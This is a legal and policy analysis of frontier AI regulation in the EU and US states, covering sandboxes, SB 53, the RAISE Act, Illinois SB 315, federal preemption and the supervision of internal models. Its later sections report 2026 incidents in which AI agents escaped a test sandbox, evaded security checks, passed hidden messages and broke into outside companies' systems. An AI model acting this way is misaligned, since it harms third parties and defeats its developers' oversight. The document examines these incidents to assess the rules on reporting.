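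Participation in an AI regulatory sandbox has the same legal effects in every member state, and any company that meets the criteria can apply. A start-up in Munich could therefore choose a sandbox in another country because its officials ask fewer questions, then use the report those officials write throughout the EU. The crypto licence that Malta granted too early posed a similar problem.

A sandbox report is worth less than a licence because other authorities can still investigate the product and the company remains liable for damage it causes. The authority running a sandbox can also stop a test if a serious risk cannot be reduced. The Commission must set common rules on admission and supervision, although such rules did not prevent the problem in Malta. It is too early to know how companies will choose between sandboxes, but they may care more about speed, language or the officials' expertise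 than about leniency.

Frontier developers have less choice. The AI Office may open its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, and the amendment reserves national sandboxes for systems under national supervision, so a developer could not use a Maltese sandbox to avoid the AI Office's supervision of its own chatbot. The risk mainly concerns companies that build on other firms' models.

Companies can also test high-risk systems on the public outside a sandbox, with approval from the country where the test takes place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company can usually go ahead, which makes countries with overworked officials more attractive. For AI in cars, aircraft and machinery, the amendment lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests. A carmaker could go to whichever country was willing, as Uber went to Arizona in 2016. But that country would have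 to agree a testing plan with the company and require qualified people to oversee the test, which Arizona did not have to do.

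## US state frontier laws and the fight over federal preemption, 2024 to 2026

The United States has no equivalent to the EU statute that decides whether EU or national authorities supervise an AI product. Three states have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful models, and the federal government tests some of those models under agreements with the companies. Since 2025 the White House and its allies in Congress have tried to preempt state AI laws, but Congress has so far refused.

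### From SB 1047 to three similar laws

California's legislature made the first serious attempt at a state frontier AI law in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have placed duties on AI developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to have a way to shut a model down completely (a "kill switch"). Industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

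Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy, which they published in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out the report's recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". SB 53 does not require a kill switch, and like other state bills that year, it focuses on transparency instead of liability, as the Carnegie Endowment observed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

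New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only with amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (Gluck, 2026) compares the amended act with California's law.

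Illinois followed with SB 315, which its legislature adopted on 29 May 2026 and its governor signed on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law requires developers to hire outside auditors, an idea that lawmakers in California and New York had considered and dropped.

CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals fail and that those close to existing industry practice become law. The record so far is consistent with this, but it is short, and Illinois's audit requirement is a partial exception. Michigan and Massachusetts have similar bills at an earlier stage, and Michigan's would also require outside audits.

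### What the three laws require

The three laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including its own later fine-tuning. By the usual estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 34 trillion tokens would just exceed that threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

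The three states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's for models with possible systemic risk. A company whose model used a third of the states' figure would have to run safety tests and report incidents to the European Commission, but would have no duties under the three states' laws. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it proves dangerous, a power no official in the three states has. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions, but the legislature would have to make any change. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that the choice is difficult because too broad a definition burdens fairly harmless models.

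Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases one and report critical safety incidents. California and Illinois also forbid developers from punishing safety staff who report dangers, but New York's act does not. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they do to prevent it. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

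Developers, not the states, decide what their frameworks promise and how much risk to accept, but a developer breaks the law if it fails to do what it wrote. It can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In SB 53, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The law's main effect is therefore to make those promises enforceable and to require any company without a framework to write one. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

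The main differences concern territory, deadlines, audits and dates:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required link to the state | None stated | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Stated only for the duty to file with the state |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
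| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |

In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state attorney general can sue for the main fines.

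### Which developers the states can reach

A developer cannot escape these laws by moving its headquarters. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers any model that operates partly in New York, so a company in Texas or Beijing is covered if New Yorkers use its model. California's statute has no territorial clause. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* mentions activity "in this State" only where it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which means every major frontier developer in the world.

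That is probably right for models on public sale. It is less clear for a model that nobody in the state can use. If a company trained and tested such a model only in Nevada, New York's law would not apply. California's law would apply as written, because lawmakers set no territorial limit, but a court might well refuse to let California regulate conduct that took place wholly elsewhere. The lack of a limit therefore makes the statute easier to challenge.

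The state laws leave out companies that build on other firms' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York does not count a business as a frontier developer if it only uses, hosts or adapts another firm's model for an application. New York also exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. In Europe, national authorities would supervise many of the products sold by companies that build on other firms' models.

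### Weak points in the state laws

The three acts impose some duties without a matching penalty, because their main fines apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could train a model above the compute threshold, and it would then have to report any critical safety incident. If it failed to report one, it would not face a fine under any of the three acts.

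The state fines are also small for the companies that do face them. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could pay up to $1.5 billion for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models, but at most $3 million in total for a first violation in each of the three American states.

The definition of a critical safety incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model only if it leads to death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, notes that models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.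 A developer would not have to report such a break-in to the states unless it also met one of these conditions. Ziosi's recommendations for California include ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Illinois's audits should give the public a better idea of whether companies keep their promises. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on its findings, but the developer chooses and pays it. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, not whether its model is safe. The company can also redact trade secrets and security details from the copies it gives the state.

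None of the three acts lets state officials test a model themselves or block its release because it is dangerous.

### Washington's attempts to stop the states

Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state frontier AI laws in 2025, before any state had enacted one, by including a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz softened the moratorium to win votes, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who proposed removing it, said Congress had shown that it "cannot legislate on emerging technology" and so should not stop states from protecting children.

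The moratorium would have opened a wide jurisdictional gap by taking away states' power to regulate AI for years without replacing their rules with federal ones. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has rarely blocked state regulation of a technology without setting federal rules for it.

Supporters tried again that autumn, hoping to add preemption to the annual defence bill. Several Republicans objected that this would infringe on states' powers, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill was not the best place for it, according to the magazine Reason (2025). The White House had also held back a draft executive order after Republicans complained.

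In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that created an AI litigation task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal money, including broadband funds, from states with "onerous" laws. According to UC Davis Graduate School of Management's *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the order's rationale was that excessive state regulation would produce 50 different regimes and make compliance harder, especially for start-ups.

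Both tools are weaker than a statute. A president cannot preempt state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. After *Ross*, a law that treats local and outside companies alike is hard to overturn, and requiring a company to publish a document on its website burdens interstate commerce only lightly. The task force's best argument is that California's law lacks a territorial clause, though a court could respond by limiting the law to models that Californians use.

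The threat to withhold money works like the conditions that NIH attached to its research grants. It is strongest against states that badly need the money, and a state can keep its law if it is willing to lose the funds. The order did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act within days, or Illinois from passing a law with an extra requirement five months later. It may have discouraged other states, but this is hard to detect because a legislator who drops a bill early leaves little trace.

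In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

### Testing by agreement and an export order

The administration's attitude to frontier risk changed in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order that would put such models through a safety process before release.

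The order that followed in June set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to a model before they release it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, also signed agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The government used compulsory powers in one case. According to CSIS, on 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government could therefore act within weeks, without a new law, when it thought a model threatened national security. But export controls are a crude way to supervise safety. The directive restricted access by citizenship, so it did nothing to prevent misuse by Americans, and it did not require Anthropic to test or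 fix anything.

These arrangements unhelpfully separate the expertise to test frontier models from legal power over their developers. CAISI has staff who can evaluate a frontier model, but it needs the developer's consent. The states can compel developers to publish plans and report accidents, but their laws don't provide for testing, and Ziosi thinks California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models. Arizona and the federal vehicle regulator had a similar problem with self-driving cars, although in that case neither had used its powers. A developer that refused to let CAISI test its next model would break no federal rule, and state officials would learn of the risks mainly from the company's own summary.

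### What the federal bills would displace

By early December 2026, Congress had received several proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. They differ most in how they would affect the states.

A draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, appeared in June. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft's backers called it the start of a national conversation, and that its rules for frontier developers closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois. On frontier safety, developers would therefore have one federal set of duties instead of three similar state ones. But the draft would also displace state AI laws well beyond frontier safety. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal frontier framework yet proposed but judges it "net-negative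 as written" because the preemption is so sweeping.

Bullock's objection suggests that preemption could leave a lasting gap. For instance, if Congress preempted a state law on chatbots for children but wrote only frontier safety rules, no specific rule would cover those chatbots. A clause that preempted only state laws on frontier developers would avoid this.

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have displaced some state laws, and Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In place of those laws, outside evaluators would have examined models without needing a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent.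 Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one then before Congress. Officials would find it very hard to meet the standard for blocking a model, because they often cannot know how close a disaster is until the model is in use.

Three other proposals would not preempt stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a survey by the publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so state laws would remain the main source of specific duties. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside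 AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most would start in September 2028. Under the current draft, New York would keep receiving incident reports in the meantime, and Illinois's audits would begin in January 2028. But if negotiators added a clause that displaced state laws as soon as the president signed the act, developers would spend a year and a half without the state duties or most of the federal ones. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that kept each state law in force until its federal replacement took effect.

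### What the November elections changed

The November 2026 elections increased support in Congress for strict federal AI rules, but such rules remain unlikely to become law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) observes that members of the new Congress want to regulate AI heavily, but that any bill must survive the veto of a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

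Londono sees an opportunity for a modest bill that deals with the main concerns, but stalemate seems at least as likely. Members who want stricter rules have little reason to give up the state laws for a weak federal one, and the president has little reason to sign a strong one that lets states go further. The current proposals will also lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

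A stalemate would keep the state laws in force and leave federal testing voluntary. The election has therefore made the three states more important to frontier developers, at least for the next two years.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that frontier models are used nationwide and pose risks nationwide. A user in Oregon could start a cyberattack that a model carries out in Ohio, and supporters say the federal government has the intelligence agencies and testers to understand such threats. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute testified in 2025 that Congress had already overridden state rules that hindered national markets in aviation, railways, and food and drugs (Thierer, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He also quoted Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who had asked Congress to preempt AI laws such as his own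 state's because they were so complicated to follow.

Another argument is democratic. If California's rules apply to every large developer, its legislature in effect writes national policy for people in other states who did not elect it. In testimony to a House committee the same year, Frazier argued that principles in the Constitution determine which government should regulate which part of AI, and that later court decisions about commerce had obscured those principles.

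In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that differing state rules proved costly and confusing for other digital technologies, and concludes that a federal law would help only if it replaced the state laws. That does not quite follow, because a federal law could add expert testing and a power to block dangerous models even if the states kept their reporting rules. Companies would also gain something if the states accepted the federal reports.

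The argument from expertise is the strongest of these, but it supports having a capable federal regulator, which does not yet exist. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare the federal government's reliance on old laws written for other industries to a programmer's quick fixes, which make each later change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. Until it does, preemption would remove the duties imposed by state laws without giving any federal agency matching powers.

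### The case for leaving the states free

Defenders of the state laws argue that Congress has had years to act and has not. Blackburn made this argument about protecting children, and it applies equally to frontier models. Mortgage lending after 2004 also supports their case, because national banks' loans got worse in states whose lending laws a federal agency had set aside.

They also argue that nobody yet knows which rules work. CSIS describes the states as test beds whose experience should inform a federal law. From January 2027, California officials will publish summaries of incident reports. New York is setting up an office that can write rules, and Illinois will find out whether firms are able to audit frontier developers. Ziosi likewise sees SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later policy.

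The experiment cannot show which law changed a large developer's behaviour, because the developer has to obey all three at once. If companies publish better safety frameworks in 2028, the cause might be Illinois's auditors, New York's new office or the AI Act. States can still learn how well each requirement works in practice, including how many incidents companies report and whether officials can use the reports.

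### Whether the state laws form a patchwork

Both sides cite large counts of state AI bills and laws, but these counts overstate how much states regulate frontier developers. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited 1,065 state bills active that year, from a Vanderbilt University database, and stressed that very few became law. The Institute for Family Studies counted 276 enacted laws, but its figure includes budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child abuse images. Most of these laws don't require a company that trains frontier models to change what it does.

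Some of the other state laws do set different rules for similar products, and companies can fairly complain about that. Polis was describing one such law, which covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. The three frontier laws are a poor example of this problem because they have the same thresholds and nearly the same definitions and basic duties. They also apply in full only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, so the president's concern for start-ups has little to do with them.

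The remaining differences between the state laws add work for developers, but no duty in one state makes it impossible to obey another. Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2028 a large developer learns that one of its models has been deceiving its safety team in a dangerous way. It must report to New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March and to California by 16 March. The states ask for much the same information: the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The company can therefore meet all three reporting duties by sending every state the same report by the earlier deadline. It must also file disclosure statements and pay fees in New York and Illinois, and hire an auditor for Illinois.

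Large AI developers will pay fees to fund their supervision in New York and Illinois. State bank examiners also depended on money from the companies they supervised, but banks could leave. AI developers cannot choose one state's supervisor in place of another's. A company would have to stop serving New Yorkers to stop paying New York's fees, so the office there has less reason to be lenient than a state banking department had.

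State lawmakers have also prepared for a federal law. All three acts let a developer meet certain state duties by following an equivalent federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. In California and New York this covers incident reports. In Illinois it can cover the whole act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal standard has broken state law, so a state attorney general could enforce a federal standard issued only as guidance. California's act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

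California and Illinois also limit what their own cities can regulate. California's act overrides any local rule adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. San Francisco, where several of these companies have offices, therefore could not regulate AI laboratories the way Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated genetic engineering in 1977. California's legislators evidently accept the case for a single standard, at least when the state sets it.

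Three agencies may still fail to share information, as Massachusetts and Colorado did before the meningitis outbreak. New York's act lets its office pass confidential reports to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have, which would suit New York's office because it is inside a financial department.

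The state laws could diverge later. Michigan or Massachusetts may add requirements, and California may change its thresholds. New differences are most likely to come from New York, because from 1 January 2027 its office can require further reports from developers by regulation, without new legislation.

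## Who supervises models used only inside companies, July to December 2026

In July 2026, models that the frontier developer OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and data. The model with the largest role was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. California's reporting rules had been in force for about six months at the time.

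Developers often use models that are not available to the public. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's internal code. They add that companies often run internal versions that comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the usual safeguards of ChatGPT's production software and instructions.

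### Who knew about the break-in, and when

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Its chronology, together with Hugging Face's own disclosure, shows who learned what:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a cybersecurity test | On-call staff, who let the test continue |
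| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server | OpenAI's incident responders; the software's maker hears of the flaw the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team, which shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own test | Hugging Face |
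| 21 July | OpenAI publishes a statement | The public |

OpenAI issued its statement eight weeks after the first warning. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand at the time what the agents' behaviour meant. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The groups therefore could not determine why the warnings in May and June had so little effect.

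It is harder to establish which public authorities knew. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion before anyone knew its source. OpenAI's July statement (2026) mentions its safety committee, outside advisers and the affected companies but no regulator, and the technical report's account of the response names none either. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Neither OpenAI nor Bonta has said publicly which law, if any, required the company to make contact.

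### Whether any law required a report

KQED concludes that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. KQED also says the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

That second point is open to argument. SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developers applies even if no one is injured, and it excludes only tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a state lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe materially increased. METR and Redwood found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented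 the Hugging Face breach*.

New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect. In California, both sides of the earlier fight over regulation now want changes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls it a mistake that the law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

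In the EU, developers of models that may pose systemic risks must promptly report any serious incident to the AI Office. This duty already applied in July, but the European Commission could not yet enforce it (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The incident involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype, and OpenAI describes only the prototype as internal. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market in July, OpenAI already had reporting duties for it. The AI Office could not have made that argument if the prototype had acted alone, which helps explain why the next case could be different.

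OpenAI did file an EU report about another episode. On 5 September it confirmed that its agents had used a dormant wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report. It did not say when the report arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki episode met the legal threshold, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and the damage to property was slight.

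The EU's Code of Practice may have made filing easier. Under the Code, reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and developers are expected to take near misses into account, a category not in the Act. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair by then, so its caution over the wiki is weak evidence of what developers will report when they are under less public pressure.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

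Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its September assessment, Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, identifies the model as Muse Spark. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

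The reporting duties were no clearer than in OpenAI's case. Without a death or injury, a developer had to report to California only if its model had deceived it in the dangerous way that SB 53 describes. In the EU, the duty to report depended on the amount of harm and on whether the model involved was on the market. KQED had warned in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, that other developers might have had them too.

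### Whether the AI Act covers internal models

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models normally begin when a developer places a model on the market. The AI Act's definition of such models also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Huxiu calls this a built-in loophole, because lawmakers were thinking of finished models that companies sell. The Next Web reaches much the same conclusion about the prototype that broke into Hugging Face.

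Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds four routes by which the Act might nevertheless apply to an internal AI system:

- the developer puts the system into service for its own use in the Union;
- the developer's internal use counts as placing the system on the market;
- the organisation using the system is established or located in the Union;
- people in the Union use the system's output.

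If a developer's engineers in Dublin used an unreleased coding agent, the first and third routes would be fairly straightforward. If only engineers in San Francisco used it, the developer might still come under the fourth route when their code went into a European product. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) calls this route difficult. Lawmakers included it partly to stop organisations from sending EU data abroad for processing and bringing back the results, and an American coding agent does not do that.

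These routes concern systems, while the duties to test for systemic risks and report serious incidents apply to models. Even if the Act covers an internal coding agent, few duties would follow from that alone. The agent might not count as high-risk, and the main duties for high-risk uses do not start until December 2027.

Under Recital 97, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo argues in Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that a developer that used an unreleased model in a working internal system in Europe could therefore have the same duties as one that sold the model.

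The same recital limits the argument because it states that the model duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accordingly treat a model as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to such a product or service or affect people's rights in the Union. A developer whose internal model wrote most of its products' code would struggle to argue that the model was inessential. But a recital only helps interpret a law's articles and cannot create a duty missing from them.

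The Act also has two exceptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reconciles them by reading the Act to cover internal deployment, unless its only purpose is scientific research, and to exempt earlier testing. Kwon and Casper also read the first exception narrowly. Developers could reply that building a better model is research and development, even if they hope to sell the result. Much depends on whether a court would accept that a model's purpose is solely scientific when the model also speeds up a company's commercial work.

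Even Pistillo's broad reading of the rules might not have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was still testing the prototype, so the exception for testing would probably have applied. The case for coverage is stronger for a model that employees already rely on for everyday work.

An unreleased model might also share the EU legal duties of a related model already on sale. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large initial training run, and count later versions by the same developer as part of the same model. OpenAI says that an internal model that took over parts of the company's systems on 19 July came from the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different later training. If the two shared an initial training run, EU duties for Astra might cover both, but they would not cover a prototype with its own initial training run.

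In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the Act may apply to unreleased models and that companies cannot assume they are exempt. Andrš thinks this matters especially if AI systems begin to create new versions of themselves, since much of that work would happen inside companies. The argument is fairly strong for a model used daily at a European office but weak for a prototype being tested in California.

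### What California and New York require for internal use

The two states' laws are clearer because both explicitly require large frontier developers to manage the risks of internal use. Developers send the state confidential summaries, normally every quarter, but these need not include the test results behind them.

New York's law requires some link to the state, which could exclude a prototype that stays on computers elsewhere. California's law has no such requirement, and OpenAI operates there anyway.

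In both states, a developer must review risks before internal use when it plans to use a model "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. Engineers who ask a model for code all day probably use it extensively, but it is less clear whether thousands of automated test runs count. The developer decides first, and officials may never learn of a model that the developer decides it has not used extensively.

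Quarterly summaries would also have come too slowly in this case. The break-in came less than seven weeks after the first unauthorised internet access in May. If California had required developers to report such access within 15 days, OpenAI's report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. This assumes the 15 days would have started when one team noticed the problem, not when senior staff understood it.

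### The gaps Kwon and Casper found

A January 2026 paper by Kwon and Casper compares the EU's rules, the California and New York laws, and a federal bill. It identifies unclear scope, assessments at fixed moments, and regulators' lack of information as the main weaknesses in the supervision of internal models. The dispute over the prototype is an example of unclear scope.

The incident also shows why a single assessment can miss a danger. Some of OpenAI's agents had trained while they could reach the internet and leave messages for one another. The agents later found a new way to pass messages during the hacking test. An assessment from before that training could not have measured what the agents learned during it. Developers must update their assessments after important changes, but they largely decide which changes are important.

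Regulators' lack of information may be the hardest problem to solve. When a company sells a model, customers, researchers and competitors can notice faults. Nobody outside OpenAI could have noticed the May warnings. Even OpenAI did not know about every copy of the models in the prototype's family. By 23 July its staff had reported shutting down all work with those models, but they later found another version still running on 29 July. A regulator with OpenAI's complete inventory would have missed that version too.

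The paper's reading of the state laws is largely correct for New York's amended act, including its point that whistleblowers lack protection. Neither state has an independent way to check a developer's summaries. But Illinois's audits, and the further reports that New York's new office can demand, could narrow the information gap if auditors and officials ask about unreleased models. The audits and reports would not settle what "extensively" means.

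The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined, would let officials request a model's code, data and weights, but its penalties would apply only once a developer released the model externally. Officials would also need some reason to ask about a model that nobody outside the company had seen.

### The AI Office's first requests

Accounts give different dates for the AI Office's first information requests, probably because they describe different steps. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the letters to 24 August. Huxiu says Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed them on 29 August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's confirmation to its midday briefing on 1 September.

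More than 30 providers received requests. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their extra duties, including incident reporting. Providers can be fined for false or misleading answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the first recipients of the Commission's requests. Huxiu says they were, but Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the Commission had not confirmed this by mid-September and that most requests went to companies not yet in informal talks with the AI Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) also reports that the Commission named no recipients and had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The two companies best known for the summer's incidents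 may therefore have avoided formal questions at first.

The Commission took a harder public line on 11 September, when its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. A recall is a serious threat to a company's products because it takes a model off the market, but it would not have affected the Hugging Face prototype, which had never been on sale and which OpenAI had already shut down.

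Euronews reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had asked both companies for information about the Hugging Face break-in and about an Anthropic model's access to three outside organisations. The Office had found the documents they shared voluntarily insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

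The Office now has some other sources of information. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may be the most useful of these sources for unreleased models because employees are often the only people who know about them.

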